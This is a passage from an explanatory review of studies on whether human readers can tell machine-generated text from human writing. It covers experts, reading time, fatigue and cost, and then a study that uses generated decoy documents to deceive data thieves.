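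Reader 2 had similar but milder trouble with Claude, wrongly flagging 9 of 30 human articles and missing 6 machine-generated ones. This reader relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude. Three of the others hadn't used Claude either and still caught at least 97% of its articles, so skill learned on one model can carry over to another, though not for everyone. Over all 300 articles, individual accuracy ranged from 79% for Reader 3 to 96% for Reader 5, so anyone relying on a single reader like these would not know in advance how accurate that reader would be.

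### Nineteen language researchers in nine languages

A larger study supports this, with a different kind of experienced reader. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the upper limit of human accuracy, so they recruited no lay readers. Their 19 reviewers ranged from final-year undergraduates with a year or two of research on detecting machine text to postdoctoral researchers. All worked on language technology, had experience with model-written text, and read in their native language. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets, which covered news, student essays, tweets, Wikipedia entries, peer reviews and other writing in nine languages. The paper was released in February 2025 and appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2026.

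Most of these readers had an easier task than Russell's readers did, because they picked the human text from a pair. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, 87.6% accuracy on pairs reflects the same ability as about 79% on single texts. Some readers also looked at a few labelled examples before starting.

| Text | Language | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (one of two collections) | Arabic | Pairs | 100% |
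| Summaries of peer reviews | English | Pairs | 99.8% |
| Answers on a question site (GPT-4o) | Chinese | Pairs | 99.6% |
| News | Japanese | Pairs | 86.4% |
| News | Vietnamese | Pairs | 80.3% |
| Academic summaries | Russian | Single texts | 80.0% |
| Wikipedia entries | Vietnamese | Pairs | 50.7% |
| Tweets in four dialects | Arabic | Single texts | 50.1% |

The readers behind the two chance-level results, on Wikipedia and tweets, had the same kind of background as the others. Wang and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia score to the training data, which contains so much of Wikipedia that models closely reproduce its style. They attribute the tweet score to the short texts and the mixture of dialects. Sixteen of the study's 21 results come from one reader each, so a low score may reflect the reader's ability as much as the difficulty of the text. When several people judged the same material,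 they did about equally well. For example, five readers of the Chinese answers scored 99% or 100%.

Across languages, the readers named five main differences. Human texts contained more concrete detail, such as figures, dates and names of institutions. They also reflected local culture and religion better and varied more in length, structure and mood. Machine texts had neater formatting, with bullet points and heading marks, and sometimes slipped into another language, such as using Chinese words in a Japanese answer.

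The formatting clue is less impressive than the others. The researchers acknowledge that the human texts may have been plain blocks because they lost their layout during collection. A reader can then score close to 100% by picking the text with bullet points, without recognising anything about the writing, and would lose that advantage if somebody copied the machine text into a plain document. When the researchers asked the same models to write in a more human way, the same readers' accuracy fell to 72.5% across 13 datasets, which would correspond to about 66% on single texts.

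Earlier studies that Wang and colleagues review show that experience with language models helps reviewers but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Guo and colleagues (2023) compared eight frequent users of language models with nine people who had seldom or never used one. On GPT-3.5's answers to questions, the frequent users averaged above 90%, while the others scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. The M4 project (2024) also used GPT-3.5, and its six reviewers were researchers who often worked with language models. They averaged 77% on Reddit answers, but individual scores ranged from 41% to 94%, so at least one experienced reviewer was wrong more often than right. On scientific abstracts, they averaged 72%, with scores from 60% to 84%.

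General ability may explain some of that spread. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* found that people with higher fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, were better at spotting machine text. Empathy and time spent on social media made no clear difference.

### Readers who know the subject

Fiedler and Döpke (2025) gave excerpts of academic writing to 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones, according to Ramos. Their overall accuracy would be about 60% if half the texts were machine-written, nearly the same as that of untrained readers in *TURING*. The lecturers wrongly flagged 36% of the human texts, a worrying rate for anyone who grades students.

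School teachers have done no better. *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024) describes two experiments, one with 89 novice teachers and one with experienced teachers, who tried to pick out ChatGPT's texts from student essays. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) reports that neither group could reliably tell the difference. Ramos also lists a study by Šindlerová and colleagues (2026), in which 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of a 17-year-old and were right 49.9% of the time. Years of reading student essays teach teachers how students write, but telling the two apart also requires knowing how language models write.

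Journal reviewers have been tested the most, usually on abstracts, the summaries that open scientific papers. In *Identification of ChatGPT-Generated Abstracts Within Shoulder and Elbow Surgery Poses a Challenge* (Stadler, Sudah and colleagues, 2025), eight experienced reviewers had difficulty telling ChatGPT's abstracts from the published abstracts of 25 articles in high-impact journals. In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, eight spine specialists with more than ten years' experience recognised 48% of the machine abstracts and wrongly flagged 44% of the human ones. Reviewers also struggled with longer texts in Jain (2026), another study in Ramos's review, where twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons read whole manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time.

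*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao et al., 2023) is an early exception. Four members of the research team, who did not know the source of each abstract, correctly identified 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. Because they were studying ChatGPT in its first months, they had probably read more of its output than most doctors had, so they may count as experienced LLM users as much as subject experts.

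The most recent test, *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), used models from the spring of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote new abstracts for 15 urology papers from the full text. Eight urologists, only one of them at senior (attending) level, judged all 60 abstracts, including the originals. They recognised 49.3% of the machine abstracts and wrongly flagged 37.6% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.3. They caught 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts but only 40% of Claude's, hardly more than the share of human abstracts they flagged. Confident answers were no more likely to be correct, and the urologists agreed with each other only at the level of chance.

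Knowing both the subject and language models has not always been enough to detect generated text either. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited people with training in machine learning, all of whom had used language models, and showed them abstracts from their field. The 33 who were asked to identify the abstracts' origin chose between three answers: human-written, machine-generated, or human-written and then edited by a machine. They were right 36% of the time, against 33% for random guessing, and labelled only 3 of 33 fully generated abstracts as such. They suspected machine involvement of either kind in 53% of the abstracts that had it and in 56% of those that didn't. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024.

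The participants' reasons show how subject knowledge can mislead. One thought a model had written an abstract because it lacked results, but a person had written it. Another blamed a model for needlessly complicated phrases that a person had written. A third praised a generated abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher". Researchers also write vague summaries and models also write clear ones, so judging an abstract's quality is a poor substitute for knowing how each of them writes.

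### Does knowing the subject help at all?

The most direct comparison comes from Doru and colleagues (2025), who gave medical texts to experts in medicine and experts in the humanities. Both could identify ChatGPT's texts, and familiarity with the content did not appear to affect accuracy. Both groups judged mainly by language, including style and coherence.

Weak evidence suggests that subject knowledge sometimes helps. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, 13 specialists tried to identify abstracts written by an early version of ChatGPT. Seven succeeded on a topic they knew very well, and four on each of two less familiar ones, but a gap of three people is too small to rely on. Results improved more when the specialists also saw the introduction and reference list, with nine or ten of the 13 answering correctly. A specialist can recognise or look up claims in a reference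 list, but an abstract can be too vague to check.

Loth and colleagues report that participants who said they were more familiar with fake news judged more accurately who wrote a news fragment, with a correlation of 0.35. They call this familiarity "domain expertise", which is misleading because it is neither knowledge of the news topic nor experience with language models. These participants may also simply have been more suspicious, which would have raised their scores because almost all the fragments were machine-written.

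### Why near-chance and near-perfect scores can both be right

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* describes the studies in this field as incomparable in almost every respect, including purpose, genre, language and model. Some of those differences can explain much of the gap.

One explanation for the different results is how researchers choose their readers. If five readers in a hundred were right 95% of the time and the rest 52%, the group would still average only 54%. In Russell's study, the researchers looked for readers like those five. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because nobody picked Wang's 19 readers for their scores, and Akpinar's participants did badly despite years of technical training.

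Text length probably explains some of the remaining difference. The articles in Russell's first batch averaged about 640 words, while abstracts typically have 150 to 250. If clues accumulate evenly, a d′ of 3.3 on 640 words would fall to about 1.8 on 200 words, which would still give 82% accuracy, well above guessing.

The studies also differ, less obviously, in how much the model had to invent. Russell's models received only a title and subtitle, so they had to make up the experts, quotations and details. Several of the best clues come from this invented material: the recurring names Emily and Sarah, speakers who all sound alike, and a lack of specifics. Hack's models had the full paper, with its real findings and numbers, and so did the model that wrote Akpinar and colleagues' fully generated abstracts. Scientific abstracts also follow a fixed pattern and a formal style whoever writes them,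 which hides many of the remaining signs. This explanation fits most of the results, but the machine summaries of peer reviews in Wang's study also drew on complete source material, and the reader still picked the human one 99.8% of the time.

To settle this, researchers could give the same abstracts to urologists and to editors like Russell's five. If the editors scored much higher, that would mean the urologists were overlooking clues. Doru's comparison is the closest to this test, but it grouped people by academic field, not by how much they wrote with language models.

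## Does spending more time on a text help?

People are better at telling human writing from machine writing when they read a text than when they glance at it, but there is little sign that spending extra minutes on it helps further. The evidence is hard to interpret because most studies let readers set their own pace, and people slow down for different reasons.

### Effort and difficulty

Choosing to spend longer on a text, perhaps to reread a paragraph or think about a quotation, should make a reader more accurate. But a text can also take longer because it contains few clues, and readers tend to be less accurate on such texts. A study that only compares quick answers with slow ones can't separate effort from difficulty, so it may find that slow answers are either more or less accurate.

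Suppose that a hasty reader and a careful one judge the same easy and hard texts, with these invented results:

| | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty reader | 20 seconds, 80% right | 60 seconds, 50% right |
| Careful reader | 40 seconds, 90% right | 80 seconds, 60% right |

On both kinds of text, the careful reader takes 20 seconds longer and is right 10 percentage points more often. Yet a researcher who pooled the answers and split them at 50 seconds would find 85% accuracy for quick answers and 55% for slow ones. If all the texts were equally hard, the slow answers would be the more accurate ones. Even then, the careful reader might be more skilled, and just as accurate when reading faster. To measure how reading time itself affects accuracy, a researcher has to assign reading times at random.

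### Harder texts take longer

In the GPT-3 paper's news test, readers spent more time per article, on average, as the models grew, while their accuracy fell towards chance. They probably took longer because the larger models' articles had fewer clues and were harder to judge, and the extra time did not make up for that. A separate group of readers judged each model's articles, and there is no reason to think that the groups with larger models tried harder. The largest model's articles were longer than the smallest's, averaging 216 words against 188, but half of each quiz was human-written, so the difference added only about 7% to the reading.

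The follow-up with longer articles encouraged close reading by showing each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and requiring readers to answer comprehension questions. But their accuracy in detecting the largest model's articles stayed near chance.

A study of a different task shows the effects of both difficulty and effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check whether greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI, matched tables in company reports. Overall, time and accuracy were unrelated, and people spent an average of 55 seconds both on tables they got right and on tables they got wrong. When the researchers left out two unusually hard tables, accuracy was slightly lower on the tables that people spent longer on. But people who spent longer were more accurate than those who spent less time, after the researchers allowed for age,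 sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI.

The slower people in that study caught more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected more of the correct ones, so they may have caught more partly because they were more willing to object. Extra time also couldn't make up for not knowing the reporting rules. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of those rules.

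### Do slower readers judge authorship better?

*Real or Fake Text?* (2022) reports that players who took longer earned more points in RoFT, a game in which players look for the sentence where a machine takes over the writing. Their time was unrelated to sentence length, which suggests that they spent more of it deciding than reading. However, a round ends when the player guesses where the switch happens, and guessing too early earns nothing. Players who guess too early therefore have both short times and low scores, which could produce the link even if reading slowly doesn't help.

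Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, found a similar pattern in 2,438 judgments of news fragments by 504 people. They divided the answers at the median time of 34 seconds:

| | 34 seconds or less | More than 34 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right about who wrote it | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| Right about whether it was true | 67.3% | 74.1% |

The authorship figures are weaker evidence than they seem because nearly all the judgments (at least 2,355 of 2,438) were of machine-generated text, as in Loth and colleagues' earlier study. Slower readers may have recognised machine text better, or they may just have been more suspicious, like the slower people in Beck's study.

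The truth figures are more convincing because the paper's other results imply that slightly more than half of the fragments were fake. With such an even mix, readers gain little accuracy just by being more suspicious. Checking a claim against what one knows also takes time, which reacting to style may not require. Loth and colleagues still call the result exploratory, since each person gave several answers and the analysis doesn't separate slow answers from people who are slow in general.

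*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) also reports answers by reading time, but it did not measure accuracy. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with the help of a chatbot. About half were warned that AI-detection software would check their work. Then 251 judges saw pairs of these pieces, one from a warned writer and one from an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges were not told that both writers had access to AI, and 35 of the 41 pieces closely matched something the chatbot had written, so most pairs contained no human-written text.

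Judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time over 1,999 comparisons. In the fastest quarter of answers, given in under 10.6 seconds, they chose it 48.4% of the time, the closest to chance of the four quarters. In the three slower quarters, they chose it 55% to 57% of the time.

The judges in the fastest quartile had hardly read anything. The survey showed the first 150 words of each of the two pieces and made judges wait 10 seconds before answering. The fastest judges answered almost as soon as they could, but most adults need more than a minute to read 300 words. Comparing them with the slower judges therefore shows the difference between almost no reading and some reading, and there was no further trend among the three slower quartiles. Opening the full texts also made no clear difference, since judges who opened both chose the warned writer 54.2% of the time, the same as the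 overall rate.

One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall preference for warned writers drops from 54.1% to 52.1%. Slower judges may have done better partly because they recognised the few pieces that a person actually wrote, but Tabach does not report reading times for those pieces separately.

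*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* provides a better test of the link between time and accuracy. In this experiment, 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Each passage was about 100 words long. Response time did not predict a correct answer when confidence, position in the session and various features of the texts were held constant. This was true both for people who learned the right answer after each pair and for those who got no feedback.

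If the researchers used natural logarithms of time, as is usual, the estimates are precise enough to make a gain of more than about three percentage points for each doubling of reading time unlikely. For people without feedback, the limit is closer to one point. Confident answers were also quicker in both groups, which is consistent with people slowing down when they find few clues. Holding confidence constant removes some of that effect of difficulty, but it could also hide part of the benefit of longer reading if reading for longer makes people more confident.

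Time limits could help show whether readers miss generated text because they make too little effort or because the task is hard, but only if different readers get different limits. *GLTR* (2019) gave 35 university students the same 90-second limit in two rounds, one with plain text and one with software that highlighted statistical patterns in the words. They were right 72.3% of the time with the software, about 18 percentage points more than without it. The software round always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain part of the gain. The students improved without extra time, but the study can't show what a longer limit would do.

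A fast reader isn't necessarily careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of machine-written stories and chose the better one on several qualities. The fastest, an English major and professional reader, typically took 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took nearly seven minutes. Leaving out the fastest reader changed the results about as much as leaving out slower readers did. The seven agreed barely more than chance would predict (alpha 0.07) despite a median time of 5.2 minutes per pair, though they were judging quality, on which readers can reasonably differ.

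### Practice and fatigue

In their April 2026 paper, Loth and colleagues report that over a long session, readers first improved with practice and then got worse as they tired. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 news fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake".

Their August paper uses judgments from the same website and suggests that the decline affects only one of the two questions. Accuracy in detecting fake news fell from 71.2% on the first ten fragments to 60.9% on fragments 21 to 30, while recognition of machine text stayed at about 56%. If fatigue is the cause, it makes people worse at judging whether news is true but not at judging whether a machine wrote it. The two accounts don't fully agree, though, because people who answer "fake" more often should catch more fake news.

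Few people continued long enough to show fatigue. If the April paper's totals are right, at most 43 of its 1,054 participants could have reached a 30th fragment. In the August data, at most 96 of the 504 participants could have reached a 21st. The early averages include everyone, while the later ones include only people who chose to continue. This change in who was answering could explain both the rise and the fall, even if no individual got better or worse.

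Other experiments found neither pattern. Tabach split each judge's answers into early, middle and late thirds, and the share choosing the warned writer stayed at 54% throughout. This is weak evidence against fatigue, since judges averaged only eight pairs each and most pairs had no right answer. The Czech participants had a longer session of 20 pairs of short passages, including three attention checks. Those who got no feedback showed no clear improvement or decline.

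None of these sessions resembles a day of reading full-length articles. Russell and colleagues expected a batch of 60 articles to take six to eight hours, and gave their readers a week. Readers could save their work and return later, so fatigue may have affected them less than it would someone marking a pile of essays in one evening.

### What careful reading costs

Russell and colleagues estimate that their readers reviewed 8 to 12 articles an hour, or one every 5 to 7.5 minutes, including the time spent writing explanations. Each reader earned $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per article and takes 25 to 37.5 minutes of combined work. Reviewing 1,000 articles of similar length would take about 420 to 625 hours of work and cost $10,000.

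The full cost was somewhat higher, at $865 per reader over the 300 articles, or about $14 per article for the panel. One of the researchers also spent around 20 hours communicating with the readers. A panel is affordable for a disputed essay or an important document, but too slow and expensive for checking everything posted on a busy forum.

Clark's crowd workers earned 25 cents per passage, an eighth of what Russell's readers earned per text, but their passages were also much shorter:

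| | Words per text | Pay per text | Pay per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Just over 100 | $0.25 | Just under $2.50 |
| GPT-3 news test | About 210 | $0.48 | About $2.30 |
| Russell and colleagues | About 730 | $2.00 | About $2.70 |

Pay per word was similar in all three, so better pay is not an obvious explanation for the much higher accuracy of Russell's experienced readers. A slower pace is not an obvious explanation either. Russell's readers worked at roughly 100 to 150 words a minute, including time for explanations. The GPT-3 researchers allowed an hour for 25 articles, or 2.4 minutes each, about 90 words a minute. The GPT-3 figure is a plan based on pilot runs, and some participants may have finished sooner.

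Asking reviewers for a written explanation makes it harder for them to skip the reading, which was a problem in studies where crowd workers rated long texts within seconds. But the four inexperienced readers in Russell's first batch also had to explain every answer, for the same $2 an article, and still scored close to chance.

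## What happens when accuracy, time and quality ratings are measured on the same fakes?

Most studies of machine text measure either how often reviewers catch it or how well they think it reads. Hu and colleagues measured both on fakes of the same documents, and also timed the reviewers. Reviewers rated one kind of fake as far more fluent than another, but they picked out the genuine document about equally often with both kinds and took longer with the more fluent one. The 2022 study used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so its results are for an older generation of machine text.

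### What decoy documents are for

A decoy document is a false file that a defender leaves for an intruder to find. In the 1980s Cliff Stoll planted bogus classified files with alarms on computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory while tracking a German hacker who was selling secrets to the KGB. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, by Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, recounts this story and points out that a decoy with an alarm may not need believable contents, because just opening it sets off the alarm.

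The decoys in Hu's study are near-copies of one sensitive document and have to seem genuine to someone who reads them. Bowen and colleagues proposed testing believability by showing someone a decoy beside a genuine document and asking which is genuine. If people choose correctly only half the time, the decoy is perfectly believable.

*FORGE* (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system that automatically generates near-copies of technical documents. The system maps the concepts in a document as a network, picks out central ones and replaces them with related concepts from an ontology, a catalogue of a field's concepts and the links between them. Ontologies are slow and expensive to build, and many fields have none. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced WE-FORGE, which uses a large collection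 of documents to learn which words appear in similar contexts. It sorts the words into clusters and replaces a noun with another from the same cluster.

### Four ways to fake a document

Hu and colleagues compared WE-FORGE with three other generators. EDA ("easy data augmentation") makes random edits, such as swapping words. Its inventors designed it to produce extra training examples for software that sorts texts into categories, so here it serves as a low benchmark. GPT-2 keeps the original's headline and first sentence and writes a new body. FDI (Fake Document Infilling), the researchers' own program, blanks out phrases in the original and uses GPT-2 to replace them.

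The researchers give the example of an abstract about reconstructing images from scans. In the original, the scientists construct a "nonnegative dictionary" from training images. WE-FORGE replaced "dictionary" with "sparsity", and "a nonnegative sparsity" is grammatical but meaningless. GPT-2's version strayed from the method and included a made-up word, "cepstrates". In FDI's version, the scientists construct "a collection of missing patches", which sounds like a real step in image processing but hides what they actually did.

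FDI keeps the headline and first sentence unchanged, because an intruder might skip a file that is plainly off topic. In the rest of the document, it scores phrases by how often their words occur and which other words they occur with. It then blanks out higher-scoring phrases at random until about a fifth of the text is missing. GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned to fill blanks, writes replacements that fit the text on both sides.

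To make GPT-2 less likely to restore the original wording, FDI divides the score of each original word by 1.2 before converting scores into probabilities. If the original word scored 6 and the only alternative scored 5, the original's chance of selection would fall from 73% to 50%. FDI and the plain GPT-2 generator use the same small model, so a difference between their results comes from the method, not model size.

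### The two quizzes

More than 40 computer science students took part. In the first quiz, they imagined they were hackers and tried to pick the original document from a set of four versions, three of which were fakes made by the same generator. The documents were abstracts of computer science papers, patent abstracts from fields such as electronics and chemistry, and Wall Street Journal news stories. The students judged 384 sets, 96 for each of four generators. Each student saw an equal number of sets from each generator, so a weak reviewer lowered all four scores alike.

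In the second quiz the students imagined they were security experts. They saw the original, labelled as such, beside four fakes, one from each generator in an unknown order. They rated every fake on several four-point scales, over 82 sets in all. Three of the scales ran roughly as follows:

| | Fluency | Coherence | Required expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | Nearly flawless, a few typos at most | The facts fit together throughout | A non-expert would struggle to spot the fake |
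| **3** | Small but noticeable errors, like a non-native writer's | Some passages are unclear | Expertise may help or save time |
| **2** | Unnatural, with errors that disturb the reading | Most of the text is confusing | Expertise is probably unnecessary |
| **1** | Garbled beyond understanding | Almost no idea what the writer means | Anyone could easily spot the fake |

The averages over all three document types were:

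| | EDA (random edits) | WE-FORGE (noun swaps) | GPT-2 (new body) | FDI (refilled phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original found | 91% | 88% | 67% | 66% |
| Minutes per set | 2.22 | 3.00 | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| Fluency | 1.76 | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.16 |
| Coherence | 1.93 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| Required expertise | 1.65 | 2.43 | 2.74 | 2.85 |

Reviewers did far better than the 25% expected from guessing, whichever generator made the fakes. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, scoring 66% when choosing among four versions takes the same ability as scoring about 83% when choosing between two, which is well above what untrained readers score in most authorship studies.

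Seeing four versions side by side probably helped reviewers, because they could find clues by comparing the versions that no single text contains. The three fakes share one generator's habits, so the original stands out. If each fake alters different words, the original is also the version that agrees with the majority at every point. A reviewer could use either clue without knowing anything about the subject.

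### A large rise in fluency and a small change in detection

The percentages convert back into whole numbers of sets, which makes it easier to compare each change in the ratings with the change in detection:

| Change of generator | Fluency | Coherence | Required expertise | Originals found, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA to WE-FORGE | +1.20 | +0.70 | +0.78 | 87 to 84 |
| WE-FORGE to GPT-2 | +0.25 | +0.09 | +0.31 | 84 to 64 |
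| GPT-2 to FDI | −0.05 | +0.33 | +0.11 | 64 to 63 |

From EDA to WE-FORGE, fluency rose by 1.20 points on a scale that spans only three points, but reviewers found only three fewer originals. Detection scores for the two generators were identical on computer science abstracts (93%) and on news stories (82%). Nearly all the improvement in deception came between WE-FORGE and GPT-2, where fluency rose by only a quarter of a point. Someone who had only the fluency ratings would have expected the big drop in detection between EDA and WE-FORGE.

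The extra fluency slowed reviewers, who spent 47 seconds longer on a WE-FORGE set than on an EDA set, about a third more. On computer science abstracts, they took only about 92 seconds to review four EDA versions totaling roughly 560 words. Few adults read that fast, so many reviewers probably stopped once they had seen enough garbled sentences. The extra 47 seconds are of some use to a defender who wants to waste an intruder's time, even though the intruder still ends up with the right document.

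A ceiling on the scores may also hide part of the difference. If reviewers answered roughly one question in ten carelessly, no score could go much above 91%, and the scores wouldn't show how much easier EDA's fakes were to spot. That would not explain why WE-FORGE's score stayed so high, since it could have been much lower.

Fluency ratings also seem to be a poor guide to detection for patents. WE-FORGE, GPT-2 and FDI had almost equal fluency ratings, between 3.22 and 3.33, but reviewers found the original in 86%, 77% and 64% of sets, respectively.

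Computer science abstracts provide a stronger example of fakes with similar ratings but different detection rates. WE-FORGE and GPT-2 scored within 0.10 of each other on fluency, coherence and required expertise, but reviewers found the original in 37 of 40 WE-FORGE sets and only 26 of 40 GPT-2 sets.

A fake news story can read fluently and still contain an error that exposes it. Hu and colleagues mention that WE-FORGE might turn "President Joe Biden" into "President Joe Trump", because its clusters group words that appear in similar contexts, as the two surnames do. The new phrase is grammatical, so a reviewer has no reason to mark down its fluency, but anybody who follows the news would notice the error. WE-FORGE's news stories scored 2.81 for fluency but only 1.84 for required expertise.

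A later method would make that swap less likely. Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, choose replacements by surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. For example, "Trump" is much more surprising than "Biden" after "President Joe". The researchers found that replacing words with others of similar surprisal deceived readers more.

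### Which gaps could be noise?

The difference between EDA and WE-FORGE has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so reviewers may have found WE-FORGE's fakes as much as 12 points harder to tell from the original than EDA's, or as much as 6 points easier. GPT-2 and FDI differ by only one original, with a margin of about 13 points. Hu and colleagues describe FDI as better than GPT-2 at misleading people on technical documents and worse on news, but the counts are too close to support either claim (24 against 26 on computer science abstracts, 14 against 17 on patents and 25 against 21 on news).

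The drop from 84 originals to 64 between WE-FORGE and GPT-2 is much stronger evidence of a real difference. If all the judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tries.

The reviewers' judgments weren't fully independent. The 1,152 fakes in the first quiz were repeat showings of 360 different fakes made from 30 articles. About three reviewers judged each fake, and an obvious mistake in it could have helped them all. In the worst case, where everyone who saw a fake gave the same answer, each generator would have only 30 independent results, and a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in 20. The true probability is somewhere between that and the figure for fully independent judgments.

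The patent results are weaker still. Each generator had 22 patent sets, of which reviewers solved 19 for WE-FORGE, 17 for GPT-2 and 14 for FDI. Even the largest gap, five sets, would arise by chance about one time in six. The fluency averages come from 18 ratings each, with totals of 58, 60 and 59 points, so changing one rating by a single grade could have halved the 0.11-point range. The patent results illustrate how similarly fluent fakes could differ in how easily reviewers detect them, but they can't establish that such a difference exists.

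If the judgments were independent, chance would produce the gap between WE-FORGE and GPT-2 on computer science abstracts less than one time in a hundred. That is better evidence, but it is also the most striking of many possible comparisons from the same results.

### What the other ratings add

Coherence ratings predicted the size of the changes in detection no better than fluency ratings did. Coherence rose by 0.33 from GPT-2 to FDI, while detection stayed the same, and by 0.09 from WE-FORGE to GPT-2, while detection fell by 21 points. Hu and colleagues attribute GPT-2's lower coherence rating to its tendency to drift off topic.

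An earlier experiment suggests that coherence can still matter. Karuna, Purohit and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Cohesion and Coherence of Fake Text to Improve Believability*, made fakes from 25 magazine articles by deleting the most important sentence from a passage. Their program then made a smoother version of each fake by replacing unclear pronouns with nouns, removing traces of the missing sentence and using the same terms before and after the gap. Twenty-five readers compared both versions with the genuine passage.

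| | Plain fakes | Smoothed fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Computed coherence | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Reader took the fake for the genuine text | 44% | 57% |

Each percentage comes from 625 answers. The readers failed to spot the smoothed fakes and even preferred them to the originals. Karuna and colleagues changed the vocabulary as well as the links between sentences, so coherence may not explain the whole effect, and their fakes left something out instead of stating something false. Still, the effect was 13 percentage points, and Hu's comparison of GPT-2 with FDI is too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size.

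Hu and colleagues also found strong positive correlations between fluency, coherence, required expertise and the reviewers' overall preference. They had expected this, since people prefer fluent, coherent fakes that take knowledge to expose. But each student rated a fake on all the scales in one sitting, so a good or bad general impression could have pulled every rating in the same direction. The correlations are also only among the ratings themselves. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the individual fakes with high ratings were the ones that fooled people in the first quiz, so any link to detection rests on the averages for the four generators. The averages for coherence and required expertise do line up in rank order with detection, but this is weak support because there are only four generators and two pairs of them are nearly tied on detection.

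The required-expertise ratings are the students' opinions, given with the original in front of them, when the changes are easiest to see. For WE-FORGE's news stories and computer science abstracts, the ratings did not match how often reviewers found the original. The students thought the fake news stories would take less expertise to expose, rating them 1.84 compared with 2.84 for the abstracts, but reviewers found 82% of the news originals and 93% of the abstract originals.

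The reviewers were computer science students, but they didn't do noticeably better in their own field. Across all four generators, they found the original in 78% of the computer science sets, 82% of the patent sets and 75% of the news sets. The document types also differ in length and style, so these results don't show that subject knowledge is useless. They do make it harder to treat a required-expertise rating of 3 as a measure of what a reader needs to know.

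It is also unclear how consistently the students used the scales. At least two students rated each set, but too few rated the same sets for the researchers to calculate agreement. Hu and colleagues did not train the students, because they feared training would teach them to recognise each generator's patterns. One student's 3 for fluency may therefore have been another's 2. This is less of a problem when comparing generators than when comparing news with patents, because a harsh reviewer marked down all four fakes of a document together.

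### Has the fake changed enough?

A decoy that differs from the original by two synonyms would score well on detection because it is very hard to spot. But it would be useless, because a thief who chose it would still get the secret. Hu and colleagues therefore added a rating for "fakeness", which measures how much the fake changes and whether the changes protect anything. On this scale, unlike the others, the highest score is not the best.

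| Fakeness | Meaning | Number of fakes | Average preference (4 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, inadequate | Only trivial edits | 39 | 1.69 |
| 2, marginal | Visible edits, but the facts hardly change | 74 | 2.20 |
| 3, moderate | Important changes in a text that stays coherent and realistic | 110 | 2.98 |
| 4, excessive | So many changes that it leaves the original topic or facts behind | 105 | 2.52 |

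Reviewers rated 61% of FDI's fakes as moderate. They put 57% of EDA's in the two lowest categories, so EDA's edits made a text hard to read without hiding much of what it said. GPT-2's fakes were often excessive, because the program discarded everything after the first sentence. Such fakes can fail in practice. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) warns that a thief may first filter out files that lack the expected keywords, and suggests that fakes should share about 70% of their words with the real document.

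GPT-2 and FDI therefore had nearly the same detection score but offered a defender different benefits, and only the fakeness rating showed the difference. Reviewers also ranked FDI's fakes highest overall, with an average preference of 3.22, against 2.72 for GPT-2, 2.52 for WE-FORGE and 1.56 for EDA.

Hu and colleagues treat the preference for moderate fakes as support for their view that a good decoy balances change against realism. The questionnaire's wording partly guaranteed that result. It defined a moderate fake as coherent and realistic with important changes, after describing an ideal fake as close enough to the original to be believable and far enough from it to protect the contents. FDI also produced 50 of the 110 moderate fakes, so reviewers may have liked them for other qualities of FDI's writing.

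### WE-FORGE did much better in an earlier test

Abdibayev and colleagues had tested WE-FORGE on ten computer science patents, with 12 fakes for each original. Ten experienced crowd workers, who were offered a bonus for the best scores, ranked the three versions most likely to be real. Their first choice was right 23% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Ten computer science graduate students were right 31% of the time. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, 31% among 13 versions corresponds to about 57% among four. Hu's reviewers found 88% of the originals among WE-FORGE's fakes, and 93% on computer science abstracts.

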